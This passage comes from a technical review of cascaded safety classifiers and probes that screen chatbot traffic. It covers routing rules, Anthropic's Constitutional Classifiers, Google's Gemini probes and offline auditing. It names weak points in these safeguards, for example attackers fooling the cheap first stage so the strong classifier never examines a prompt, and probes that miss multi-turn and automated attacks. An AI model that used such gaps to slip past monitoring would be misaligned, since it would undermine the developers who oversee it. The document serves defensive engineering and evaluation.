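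Few training examples had the label 1, so Lee and colleagues had a language model write seven paraphrases of each example, labelled them in the same way, and roughly balanced the two labels in each training batch. The paraphrases helped, but adding more beyond a certain number made no difference, probably because they weren't varied enough.

The comparison rule measures uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the 1B model's probability that an item is harmful, then

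entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and close to 0 when the model is nearly certain. Lee and colleagues escalated items with an entropy above 0.5, which means a *p* between about 0.11 and 0.89. The table shows how well each rule picked out the items on which only the 8B model was right, measured by F1:

| Test set | Entropy | SafeRoute |
| --- | --- | --- |
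| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 0.311 | 0.505 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts with responses | 0.295 | 0.543 |
| ToxicChat | 0.400 | 0.568 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.417 | 0.350 |
| XSTest | 0.247 | 0.499 |
| HarmBench | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Average | 0.347 | 0.496 |

This routing F1 measures how well the router picks items to escalate, whereas the F1 of the safety verdicts measures how well items are classified. On WildGuardMix with responses, an ideal router would escalate about 86 of the 1,689 items to the 8B model. If the router's precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.543 would mean that it found about 47 of the 86 and escalated about 39 others unnecessarily. Escalating every item would give a routing F1 of only about 0.10.

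The router was trained on other examples from WildGuardMix, but it also beat entropy on three of the four unrelated test sets. It did worse than entropy on the fourth, OpenAI Moderation, which consists of passages of web text. The router may have learned patterns of error specific to chatbot conversations.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to entropy. When Lee and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the 1B model's scores, the average F1 fell to 0.166. Temperature scaling doesn't change which items have the highest entropy, so the fall must come from keeping the entropy cut-off at 0.5 while the scores changed. A better cut-off might also have raised the average F1 of 0.347 for entropy without temperature scaling.

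Lee and colleagues also measured latency. The router added less delay than any of the entropy-based rules, which often used the 8B model when it didn't help. The cascade's safety F1 was clearly higher than the 1B model's and comparable to the 8B model's. With IBM's Granite Guardian 3-8B as the larger classifier, the average routing F1 was 0.527 for the router and 0.365 for entropy. With this larger model, the router gave a better balance of speed and accuracy on four of the six test sets. On the other two, OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench, it was faster than some entropy-based rules but improved the safety verdicts slightly less.

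They also prove a limit on how much routing errors can cost:

cascade's loss ≤ ideal chooser's loss + M × √(share of items routed wrongly)

Here a loss is the average penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, and M is the root-mean-square difference between the two classifiers' penalties. The guarantee is weak because it depends on the square root of the router's error rate. If the router chooses wrongly for 4% of items, the extra loss could be as high as 0.2 × M.

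Lee and colleagues note that the router has no information about what the larger model knows. Adding the larger model's internal representations made the router more accurate, but it also made the whole system slower than using the larger model for everything. They also note that the router depends on training examples that represent the product's traffic, especially near the boundary between easy and hard items. A developer would presumably have to relabel the examples and retrain the router after replacing either classifier.

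False alarms and misses also get the same label. A developer who mainly wants to catch misses could instead give the label 1 only to harmful items that the small classifier passes and the larger one flags. The router would then learn from misses the small classifier was confident about as well as those it was unsure about.

Pona and colleagues train a router to predict how much escalation would help, which they call the delegation value:

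delegation value = larger model's probability for the correct label − small model's probability for the correct label

In the car example this is close to 1, and their router escalates the conversation. In the wrist example it's −0.95, and the router leaves the conversation with the small classifier. When the cascade could escalate at most 35% of items, their method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than escalating the most uncertain items. It also raised AUROC, the probability that a random high-stakes item scores above a random low-stakes one, by 4.0 points. The advantage remained when both methods combined the two models' scores in the same way, so the way scores were combined doesn't explain all of the gain.

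Their method also uses held-out examples to set the threshold so that escalations stay within the budget with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee assumes that live traffic resembles those examples. If the product becomes popular with a new group of users, the cascade may escalate far more than planned. Half the test items were high-stakes, so the gains in accuracy don't show how the method would perform when harm is rare.

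### OpenAI's topic screen

OpenAI uses a cascade for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall first flag content on these subjects, and Safety Reasoner then reviews what they flag. It classifies the chatbot's output into detailed categories, which OpenAI uses to decide how the product should respond.

The first stage therefore identifies the subject and leaves the judgment of harm to the second. This could help with softly worded requests, which safety classifiers often miss, as Karne found. A request for help with a dangerous virus may sound innocent, but it's still recognisably about biology. The disadvantage is that the reasoning model also has to read a lot of harmless content, including students' homework questions.

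This helps explain why safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI often starts with stricter policies and a lot of computation when it releases a model, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks, so the long-run share may be lower. The 16% also covers other uses of Safety Reasoner, such as checking images and videos.

According to *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), OpenAI's two-stage system for biology covered all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models and examined user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. The second-stage reasoning model reviewed only what the first-stage topic classifier selected, so the classifier's recall was especially important.

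### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version of the system, which wasn't a cascade. One classifier checks every prompt, and another checks every response as the chat model writes it. A language model generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An early prototype was hard to break but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

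A later version used smaller classifiers and more examples of harmless content. It blocked over 95% of automated attacks in a test, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. Checking everything twice added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chat model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

Anthropic's January 2026 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compares four systems. The "exchange classifier" judges a response together with its prompt, which the earlier response classifier did not do. The table gives each system's computing cost relative to the previous generation, the share of production traffic it refused, and how often paid attackers found a serious weakness:

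| System | Relative cost | Refusal rate | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe followed by a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 / 0.43, or 77%, of the cascade's total, which matches the share Anthropic reports. The cascade accounts for only part of the saving over the single exchange classifier, since Anthropic attributes a threefold reduction to the updated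 second-stage classifier alone.

Once the first stage accounts for most of the computation, sending fewer items to the larger classifier saves little. Anthropic therefore replaced the first-stage text classifier with a linear probe. As a chat model processes text, it produces numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a score. The chat model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter chat model, Anthropic estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

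The probe scores the whole exchange while the chat model is writing, and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The final verdict combines both stages:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × text classifier's score

The scores in this formula are logits, the raw values before conversion to probabilities. Because the final verdict includes the probe's score, a high probe score can still lead to a refusal when the text classifier's score is borderline. In the simple cascade with 81% recall, the first classifier's score had no effect after escalation.

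Anthropic ran the system for a month in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it judged live traffic without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of the traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe escalated. Blocking everything the probe escalated would therefore have caused about a hundred times as many refusals as blocking only what the full system flagged.

Anthropic compares this 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers, but the table suggests a smaller improvement. Anthropic's own implementation of the previous generation refused 0.073%, and both the exchange classifier and the earlier cascade refused less than the final system. The saving in compute is much clearer than the improvement in refusals.

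The evidence on attacks is also weaker than it appears from the rates alone. Attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 queries. If the system had been as easy to break as the previous generation, we would expect them to have found about 3.7. Even then, assuming discoveries were independent, there would have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system may well be stronger, but a single discovery isn't enough to establish by how much.

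### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini that were informed by this research. The paper's cascade allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and otherwise sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model instructed to act as a classifier.

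The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with the probe that the researchers selected for further tests and with a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Misses on short harmful prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
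| Misses on very long harmful prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Misses on harmful multi-turn conversations | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Misses on known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Misses on automated attacks | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The simple probe misses almost every long harmful prompt because it averages a short harmful request with hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It matches or beats the language model on short, long and known attacks, but misses about twice as many harmful conversations and automated attacks.

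The cascade had a lower overall error than either classifier alone when it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the confidence intervals overlap.

They report that a cascade can beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same, escalating 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as escalating all of them. The 8% and the fiftieth may come from different thresholds, or the escalated prompts may be much shorter than average. A developer should therefore estimate the saving from both the number and length of the prompts the cascade would escalate.

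The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. This usually helped a little, but choosing a better type of probe helped much more. Training on very long prompts also improved results on them, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Even the best methods didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

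### What the cascade leaves for offline review

The second classifier's records contain only items that the first stage escalated, so a developer who used only those records to estimate what share of harmful content the first stage escalates would always get 100%. In the example with 1,000 harmful items, the first stage passes 80 that never appear in these records. The developer can find them only by examining traffic that the first stage passed.

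Cunningham and colleagues point out that sending only doubtful items to the larger classifier can help an attacker. If someone can make the weak first classifier confident that a harmful prompt is safe, the strong one never examines it. Good results on a fixed test set don't rule this out, and the researchers hadn't tested their own cascades against people trying to fool the first stage.

Running the larger classifier on a random sample of the passed traffic takes little extra compute. If the first stage passes 95% of traffic and the developer samples 1% of that, the average compute in the earlier example rises from 2.35 to 2.61 times that of the small classifier. Finding enough misses is harder. If the 1,000 harmful items came from a million conversations, the sample would contain about 9,500 conversations and, on average, less than one miss. With 100 million conversations at the same rate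 of harm, the sample would contain about 80 misses. The larger classifier would flag about 40 of them, along with up to 4,750 harmless conversations.

A developer with less traffic can sample more heavily from items that scored just below the escalation threshold, as in the earlier three-group design. People also have to read some of the sampled conversations that the larger classifier passes, because it would miss half of the 80.

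The offline model should also differ from the one in the cascade's second stage. In the example where only the larger classifier can block, the cascade misses 190 harmful items. The first stage never escalated 80 of them, and the larger classifier examined and passed the other 110. Running the same larger classifier over the logs would find 40 of the first group and, if its verdicts don't change, none of the second. It would therefore find 21% of the live system's misses, compared with 60% when the small classifier worked alone. A developer who moves the larger classifier into the live system needs something else to check it, such as a classifier from another family or human reviewers.

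### Whether probes remove the need for a separate model

A company that runs its own chat model may still benefit from a separate offline classifier, even though a probe can score every exchange with very little compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past its safeguards. At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as many as the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than either alone.

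These results are a good reason not to run a costly text classifier on all traffic, but weaker evidence that the probe needs no independent check. The attackers hadn't been targeting the probe, and it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Google's selected probe missed more than a quarter of harmful multi-turn conversations. Neither company's results would reveal kinds of attack missing from its test data.

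A probe also depends on one chat model. Manohararajah and Thangarasa note that a developer has to train a new probe for each model, and that a company using another provider's model can't read its activations. Logs usually contain text and not activations, so to run a new probe on old conversations, the developer would have to process them all again with the chat model that the probe was trained on. A text classifier can examine conversations from any chat model, which makes it more useful for comparing products or checking records from before an upgrade.

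Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose making text classifiers fast enough to check everything. They work for a company that is designing a chip for this, and estimate that a 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 1 millisecond per verdict on it, compared with 39 milliseconds on a current NVIDIA processor. The 1-millisecond figure comes from a simulation because the company hasn't manufactured the chip. If the estimate is right, a developer could run the classifier on every prompt and every part of every response without first deciding which ones look suspicious. A 27-billion-parameter classifier would be too large for the chip, and the developer would still need to find out what the smaller one misses.
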